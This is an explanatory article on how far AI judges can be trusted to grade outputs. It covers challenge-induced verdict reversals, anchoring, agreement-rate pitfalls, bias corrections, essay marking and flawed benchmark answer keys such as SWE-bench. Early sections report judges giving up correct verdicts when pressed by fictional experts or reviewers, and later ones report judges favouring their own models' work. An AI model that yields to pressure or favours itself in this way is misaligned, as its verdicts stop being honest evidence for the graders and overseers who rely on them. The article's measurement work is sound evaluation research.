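A grader who disagrees with an AI judge can often get it to change its verdict by objecting. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, challenged the verdicts of nine models on tasks such as spotting unsafe or toxic text. Asking again with only trivial changes to the prompt altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. The table shows how often yes-or-no verdicts changed when someone objected.

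| Challenge | Changed after one challenge | Changed after ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| An expert disagrees | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| Several reviewers disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% |
| Another AI argues back | 30.5% | 54.5% |

Citing the fictional reviewers was the most effective opening. The researchers deliberately chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the rates for scripted challenges were about 5 to 13 percentage points lower. The study did not test people with the same challenges, so it can't show whether AI judges give way more easily than human graders.

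When a scripted challenge changed a verdict, the change was for the worse 56% to 63% of the time. This alone doesn't show that the judges were bad at reconsidering, because if a judge is right on 68% of items and reverses verdicts at random, 68% of the reversals will be mistakes. A more useful measure is whether a judge reverses a larger share of its wrong verdicts than of its right ones.

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) tested two older judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on choosing the better of two chatbot replies. The judges changed only 2 of 200 verdicts when asked the same question again. They changed 49% when a challenge favoured the other reply and 74% when it claimed that experts disagreed. If human preferences are taken as the right answers, the judges gave up 54% of their wrong verdicts and 45% of their right ones.

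If a judge reverses its verdict when challenged, that is weak evidence that the first verdict was wrong. The judges' first verdicts were right 68% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a first verdict was right falls only to 64% if the judge reverses it and rises to 72% if the judge keeps it. A grader who argues a judge out of its verdict therefore learns very little, unless the judge gives a new reason that she can check.

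In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which reply to argue for without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half the challenges supported the verdict. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts after the challenges, but were no more likely than before to choose the reply that the challenge favoured.

The judges' stated confidence did not help identify fragile verdicts, because it was always at least 70%. Disagreement between the two judges was a better sign. When challenges favoured the other reply, verdicts changed 75% of the time where the judges had initially disagreed and 43% where they had agreed. *Jagged Judges* similarly found that verdicts were least stable on the items on which the nine models disagreed most.

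### Agreement from a judge that knows the grader's opinion

If a judge has seen the grader's opinion, its agreement is not independent support for her answer. Suppose the 80%-accurate grader and the 65%-accurate judge err independently. If the judge has not seen her answer and agrees with it, she should be 88% sure she is right. Now suppose she tells the judge her answer first, and it abandons contrary verdicts at the rates Dutta and Moharir measured, which were 54% for wrong verdicts and 45% for right ones. Its agreement should then make her only 84% sure. If she claims expert authority and the judge abandons 74% of its contrary verdicts, right or wrong, its agreement should make her 81% sure, hardly more than the 80% she started with.

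If a judge still disagrees after seeing the grader's answer, its verdict should count at least as much as if it had never seen her answer. At the 54% and 45% rates, her confidence should fall to 64%, compared with 68% if the judge had not seen her answer. The rates come from a different task, but her confidence should also fall further with any other judge that gives up its wrong verdicts more readily than its right ones.

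An AI judge may anchor to the grader's provisional score if that score is in the file it reads, and a second AI may anchor to the first one's label in the same way. An organisation that wants to count agreement as evidence should record the grader's answer and each judge's verdict separately, before any of them can see the others. They can still discuss the item afterwards, which may uncover a fault that the grader can confirm for herself.

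## Agreement and disagreement in grading as it is practised

Before an organisation lets an AI judge do some of its graders' work, it usually checks how often the judge agrees with people. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Several people rate each output in a test set, the evaluators combine the ratings into one gold label per output, and a judge that matches most of the gold labels counts as good. The resulting percentage is easy to understand but shows little about how far to trust a verdict.

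### What a high agreement rate can hide

The agreement rate depends heavily on what share of the outputs is correct, which is why approving every output would have produced about 92.5% agreement in the Singapore study. If a chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly, a program that approved 95% of its answers at random would agree with perfectly accurate graders 90.5% of the time. The program would also give the chatbot the right overall score, but its verdicts on individual answers should not influence a grader.

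Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with a high agreement rate can still rank models wrongly. They define a judge's bias as the share of outputs it approves minus the share that is correct. A judge that agrees with the gold labels on 90% of outputs can have a bias of up to 10 percentage points in either direction, and the bias can differ from model to model. The judge might therefore score one model 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, so it reliably ranks only models whose true scores are more than 20 points apart. Leading models often differ by a few points, so ranking them without further assumptions would require an agreement rate above 99% for every model.

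A judge can even rank models in reverse order of accuracy. Suppose evaluators use a judge's own answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions as the answer key, and the judge is right on 800. Model A gets those 800 right and 50 more. Model B gets the 800 right and 100 more. On the other questions, each model gives the same wrong answer as the judge, so A matches the key 950 times and B only 900 times, although B is more accurate. A model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for ten of the best models of mid-2024, the ranking changed a great deal, although Llama was right on 79% of the questions.

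### How many human labels a judge can save

Evaluators can remove a judge's bias with a modest number of human labels. For example, a judge might approve 88% of 10,000 answers. If people approve 80% of 500 answers from the same model and the judge approves 87% of those 500, the judge's approval rate is about 7 points too high, so the corrected score is 81%.

The corrected score is only as precise as the estimate of the bias, and that rests on the 500 human labels. More verdicts from the judge do not help beyond a certain point. Dorner and colleagues show that, however many verdicts the judge supplies, the human labels can do the work of at most

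1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. The table applies this formula to an invented judge that agrees with the gold labels 90% of the time and makes as many mistakes in one direction as in the other.

| Share of the model's answers that are correct | What 500 human labels are worth with the judge's help |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,389 labels |
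| 70% | 1,192 labels |
| 90% | 623 labels |
| 95% | 501 labels |

The judge's agreement rate is the same in every row, but using the judge nearly triples the value of the human labels for the weakest model and adds almost nothing to their value for the strongest.

The paper's main theorem shows that a judge can at best halve the human labelling if its agreement rate is no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy, which is the case that matters most in overseeing new models. Roughly speaking, this is because people have to measure how often the judge errs, and if it errs at least as often as the model, that takes about as much work as grading the model directly. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle cut the labelling to a quarter.

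In tests on a multiple-choice exam and on comparisons of chatbot replies, the gain was usually well below a factor of two. With yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded two only when the strongest models then available judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give probabilities helped somewhat. The models tested are old, but the theorem does not depend on the models used. It assumes that judging is about as hard as the task itself, so a judge that can check programs by running good tests may escape the limit. The limit also applies to human crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they grade.

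### Correcting a score with two error rates

An evaluator who subtracts a fixed bias has to estimate it again for each model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presented a correction in 2026 that uses the judge's two error rates instead. People label a sample of outputs, from which the evaluators estimate q₁, the share of correct outputs the judge approves, and q₀, the share of incorrect outputs it rejects. If the judge approves a share p of a new set of outputs, the share that is really correct is about

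(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In one of their examples, a judge approves 90% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones. It would score a model that is right half the time at 60% and one that is right 95% of the time at 87%. The formula corrects these scores to 50% and 95%. Without the correction, the judge overrates models that are right less than 75% of the time and underrates those that are right more often.

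This method is more reliable when the model changes. Suppose people had labelled the outputs of an older model that was right 60% of the time. The judge would have approved 66% of them, 6 points too many. Subtracting 6 points from the new model's 87% would give 81%, which is 14 points too low, while the formula still gives 95%. But the formula works only if the judge's error rates are the same for both models, and judges tend to grade models more leniently when those models make mistakes similar to their own.

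A judge that approves too many incorrect outputs gives imprecise scores even after correction. If it approves 96% of correct outputs and 75% of incorrect ones, the correction divides by the difference between these rates, 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the share of outputs it approves becomes an error of nearly five points in the corrected score. Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be for corrected scores to be more precise than scores from the same number of human labels alone. None of the judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot replies, was that accurate, though the stronger ones came closer.

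Both corrections fix an average without changing the individual verdicts. But a grader also needs the two rates that Lee and colleagues estimate to apply Bayes' rule, so they are far more useful to her than a single agreement rate.

### Outputs with more than one reasonable rating

Some outputs have no single correct label. A grader may consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for a sarcastic comment, depending on how she reads the instructions. If the form allows only one label, she might pick "not toxic" while the judge, which also rates both as reasonable, picks "toxic". The evaluators would record a disagreement even though their assessments of the comment are the same.

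Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy, and they prove that forced choices lose information that nobody can recover. For example, if graders label 40 of 100 comments toxic, it could be that 40 are clearly toxic and 60 clearly harmless, or that 20 are clearly toxic, 40 could go either way and the graders happened to call half of those toxic. A moderator who wants to remove anything that might reasonably count as toxic should remove 40 comments in the first case and 60 in the second.

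The study compared eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. It checked which judge evaluators would choose if raters had to pick one label (a forced choice), and which they would choose if raters could mark every label they found reasonable. In the most extreme case, a toxicity task, the forced choices ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second from last. With the fuller ratings, Mistral Small was the best of the eight, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. Evaluators can fix this with little effort by asking raters to mark all the labels that could apply, or by adding a "maybe" option and explaining when to use it.

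### An AI grader for professional work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI measured an AI grader against experts on tasks where human comparison is expensive. The tasks came from 44 occupations and included drafting legal documents and designing a factory layout. Experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and took more than an hour over each comparison. The researchers also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons for 220 of the tasks.

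Agreement on each comparison counted as 1 if both graders made the same choice, 0 if they made opposite choices and 0.5 if only one of them called it a tie. A coin toss would score 50%. Agreement was 65.7% between the AI grader and the experts, and 70.8% among the experts.

The gap of five percentage points in agreement probably understates how much less accurate the AI grader is than the experts. Suppose there were no ties, all tasks were equally hard and everyone erred independently. Two experts who agreed 70.8% of the time would then each be right about 82% of the time, while the AI grader would need to be right only about 74% of the time to agree with them as often as it did. The accuracy gap is wider because experts' mistakes sometimes match the AI's and sometimes contradict it when it is right. Under the same assumptions, an expert would be right about 62% of the time when disagreeing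 with the AI grader and about 93% of the time when agreeing with it.

The AI grader did worse on some models than its average agreement with experts suggests. It agreed with experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with evidence that models often favour their own responses. Both kinds of agreement were highest for the less capable models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's and seldom won. If experts prefer the professional's work 85% of the time, a grader that always chose it would agree with them 85% of the time. The AI grader is least useful for new models close to the experts' level, which are the ones developers most want to assess.

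The figures also leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the AI grader could not reliably grade them, for instance because they required internet access or a programming language other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

### AI marks for university essays

A team led from Cambridge found wider gaps in essay marking. For OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (May 2026), they had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three British universities. They tried 27 versions of the instructions for each model, kept the one that worked best on a fifth of the essays, and combined the three models' marks. The table compares the combined marks with the official ones. The last column measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, correcting for chance and penalising large gaps more heavily.

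| University | Same degree class | Average gap, marks out of 100 | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The same system, with the same instructions, matched the official degree class nearly twice as often at one university as at another. University of Cambridge researchers suspect that the range of marks explains this, since it was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. When most essays deserve the same class, a marker who gives everyone that class will often be right. This is probably not the whole explanation, because agreement was also higher at Cambridge on the measure that corrects for chance. An agreement rate from one institution therefore does not reliably predict the rate at another.

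The models agreed with each other more than they did with people. In over 99% of cases, at least two of the three gave the same degree class. They also made similar errors. All three marked too close to the middle, giving several points less than the examiners to an essay marked 75 and several points more to one marked 50. They also tended to reward long essays, varied vocabulary and complex sentences, which were almost unrelated to the examiners' marks. An examiner whose mark differs from three matching AI marks should therefore count the three as little more than one opinion.

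OpRaise treats the official marks as correct, which may exaggerate the bunching. An essay that receives 75 is more likely than an average one to have had a generous examiner, so even a perfect marker would on average give such essays less than 75. But examiner error does not explain why the models rewarded length and vocabulary.

The report suggests using large gaps between human and AI marks to pick essays for a second look, and leaving the final mark to a person. The bunching of the AI's marks complicates this. If the AI usually gives about 69 to essays that examiners mark at 75, a 69 casts little doubt on an examiner's 75, but a 55 would be a good reason to reread the essay. A university that flagged every gap of six marks or more would repeatedly send back its best and worst essays, mostly because of the bunching. It would do better to flag gaps that are unusual for the mark the examiner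 gave.

### Correcting a judge's labels instead of writing new ones

In all of these comparisons, people graded without seeing the AI's verdict. It is quicker to have them review the judge's labels and change any they think are wrong. The University of New Hampshire article that warned about showing verdicts first calls the result the "Rubber-Stamp Effect" and points out that it does lasting damage when the corrected labels become the standard for the judge.

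Suppose a judge labels 1,000 outputs and gets 200 wrong. Reviewers who can see its labels correct 120 of those errors and miss 80. The judge's true accuracy is 80%, but it scores 88% against the reviewed labels because the 80 missed errors count as correct. If the developers then put some of the reviewed labels into the judge's prompt as examples, some of the missed errors will be among them, marked as correct.

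Labels written blind have faults too, since the grader's own mistakes make the judge look worse than it is. Evaluators can detect this by having a second person grade the same outputs blind. Two graders who are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors, would agree with each other only 74.5% of the time, so the evaluators would know that much of the disagreement with the judge came from the graders' mistakes. Comparing two sets of corrected labels would not expose the reviewers' mistakes in this way, since two reviewers who both accept the judge's errors will also agree with each other.

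Blind labels can also be inconsistent. According to the New Hampshire article, people refine their criteria as they grade, and some criteria depend on the outputs they see. A person's early and late labels may therefore follow different standards.

A small Polish study shows why teams choose the quicker method of letting graders see the model's labels. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) used the model DeepSeek-V3 to label short texts for 24 qualities, such as "angry", "ironic" or "trustworthy". Two annotators checked the labels on 40 texts, and their agreement with the model and with each other was between 70% and 80%. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so they showed the labels again for another 160 texts.

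The decision was understandable for two people on a subjective task, but the result is weak evidence that the labels did no harm. The researchers give neither the size of the fall nor the number of texts labelled blind, and the annotators did the blind round second, after they had practised. Readers also cannot tell from agreement scores whether the labels themselves changed. In the study's final figures, which seem to come from annotators who could see the model's labels, both annotators agreed with the model slightly more than with each other (scores of 0.82 and 0.80, against 0.79). Anchoring would produce that pattern, but so would a model that was more consistent than either person, and the differences are small.

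Blind grading adds less time if graders do it for only some items. At the rate Langner and colleagues found, grading one item in ten without seeing the model's labels would lengthen the whole job by about 5% and give the organisation an independent sample to compare with the rest.

### When a model and the answer key disagree

Even carefully made gold labels contain mistakes, and a model's disagreement with a label may expose one. The more accurate the model, the more likely this is. Suppose 5% of the gold labels on a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong. If a model that is right 65% of the time disagrees with a label, and their errors are independent, there is only about a 9% chance that the label is wrong. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the chance is 50%. Evidence from strong models is therefore a poor guide to how seriously to take a weaker judge that contradicts a gold label.

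OpenAI has published two audits of this kind, both of programming benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix a bug in real software, and automatic tests check the fix. Three experts had approved each of the 500 problems in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new check of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required a specific detail of the original fix. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so many valid fixes failed.

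The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model kept failing. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. The audit did not cover the other 362, where the opposite flaw, a test that accepts wrong repairs, would be most likely to go unnoticed. When a model passes such a test, its result matches the key, so nobody has a reason to check it.

When a faulty answer key requires something that a competent solver could not have known, a matching answer is evidence that the solver had seen the key. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. In one case, the model's reasoning showed that it knew from the software's release notes about a feature the tests required. It had apparently seen information about the answer during training.

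In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the company had withdrawn its recommendation. A developer has an interest in blaming the test when its models fail, so outside checks are valuable. One such check, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, examined the whole set and classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. The two estimates differ partly because people must decide how unclear a task has to be before it counts as broken. On either estimate, a grader who assumed that every failed test meant a faulty program would often be wrong.

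### Why hard questions have worse answer keys

Benchmark makers often keep only the questions that current models fail, so that the test stays difficult. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, used this filter. The filter also keeps questions whose answer key is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is marked as failing.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 candidate questions with open-ended answers, 300 have a wrong key. A filter keeps only the questions where a model's answer doesn't match the key. The model answers 85% of the other 9,700 questions correctly, so the filter keeps the 1,455 it fails. The filter also keeps all 300 questions with wrong keys, because the model matches none of those keys. Wrong keys therefore rise from 3% of the candidates to 17% of the 1,755 questions kept. With a better model, which is right 95% of the time, the filter would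 keep only 785 questions, and 38% would have a wrong key. Expert review before publication can remove many of the errors, but the reviewers start with a much higher share of wrong keys than the question writers submitted.

A filtered benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how often a judge errs. Where the key is wrong, evaluators will record a mistake for a judge that correctly accepts a right answer, and none for a judge that only compares outputs with the key. Experts did not filter SWE-bench Verified in this way when they assembled it, but OpenAI's choice of 138 problems to audit had the same effect, and probably accounts for much of the audit's high rate of flawed problems.

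### Finding the errors that nobody disputes

Many organisations save money by having a specialist review only the items on which the grader and the AI judge disagree. This misses the errors they share and makes the grader look more accurate than she is. If the grader is wrong on 200 of 1,000 outputs and the judge on 350, with 150 errors in common, they disagree on 250 items, which contain 50 of the grader's errors. Even if the specialist settles every disagreement correctly, 150 errors remain among the 750 agreements. The organisation sees only 50 of the grader's mistakes and may conclude that she is right 95% of the time, when she is right 80% of the time.

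The missing errors are all among the agreements, so the organisation needs to check a random sample of those rather than review more disagreements. If a specialist who made no mistakes graded 100 agreements, she would find about 20 errors. The estimated error rate among agreements would then be 20%, give or take 8 percentage points, or somewhere between 90 and 210 errors in all. The sample needs to be random because an auditor who picks items that look doubtful will miss the errors that look convincing to everyone.

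The specialist should grade without seeing either verdict. If she knows that two earlier checks agreed, she has a strong reason to go along with them, and she will repeat the mistake the audit was meant to find. Hiding the verdicts won't prevent this if she knows that her pile contains only agreements, so the organisation can mix in some of the disagreements, which she has to grade anyway.

Specialists make mistakes too. One who is right 90% of the time, whatever the item, would dispute about 26 of the 100 agreements instead of the 20 that are wrong, because she would wrongly dispute 8 good ones and miss 2 bad ones. The correction by Lee and colleagues works here as well. She confirms 74% of the agreed grades, so the share that is really correct is (0.74 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 80%. No formula can correct for errors she shares with the grader and the judge. If they both relied on an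 out-of-date tax guide, a third person using the same guide will confirm their errors. The audit should therefore use better evidence than the first check did, such as the current tax rules or a full run of the program, or allow more time.

The rarer the errors, the larger the sample must be. If 1% of agreements are wrong, the specialist must grade about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. An organisation can find more errors with the same effort by sampling more heavily from outputs that both the grader and the judge approved, because most shared errors are there when the judge approves too much. OpenAI found faults in responses that a grader had rated flawless by using a critic to select them. This method cannot replace the random sample, because it misses faults that the critic cannot detect.
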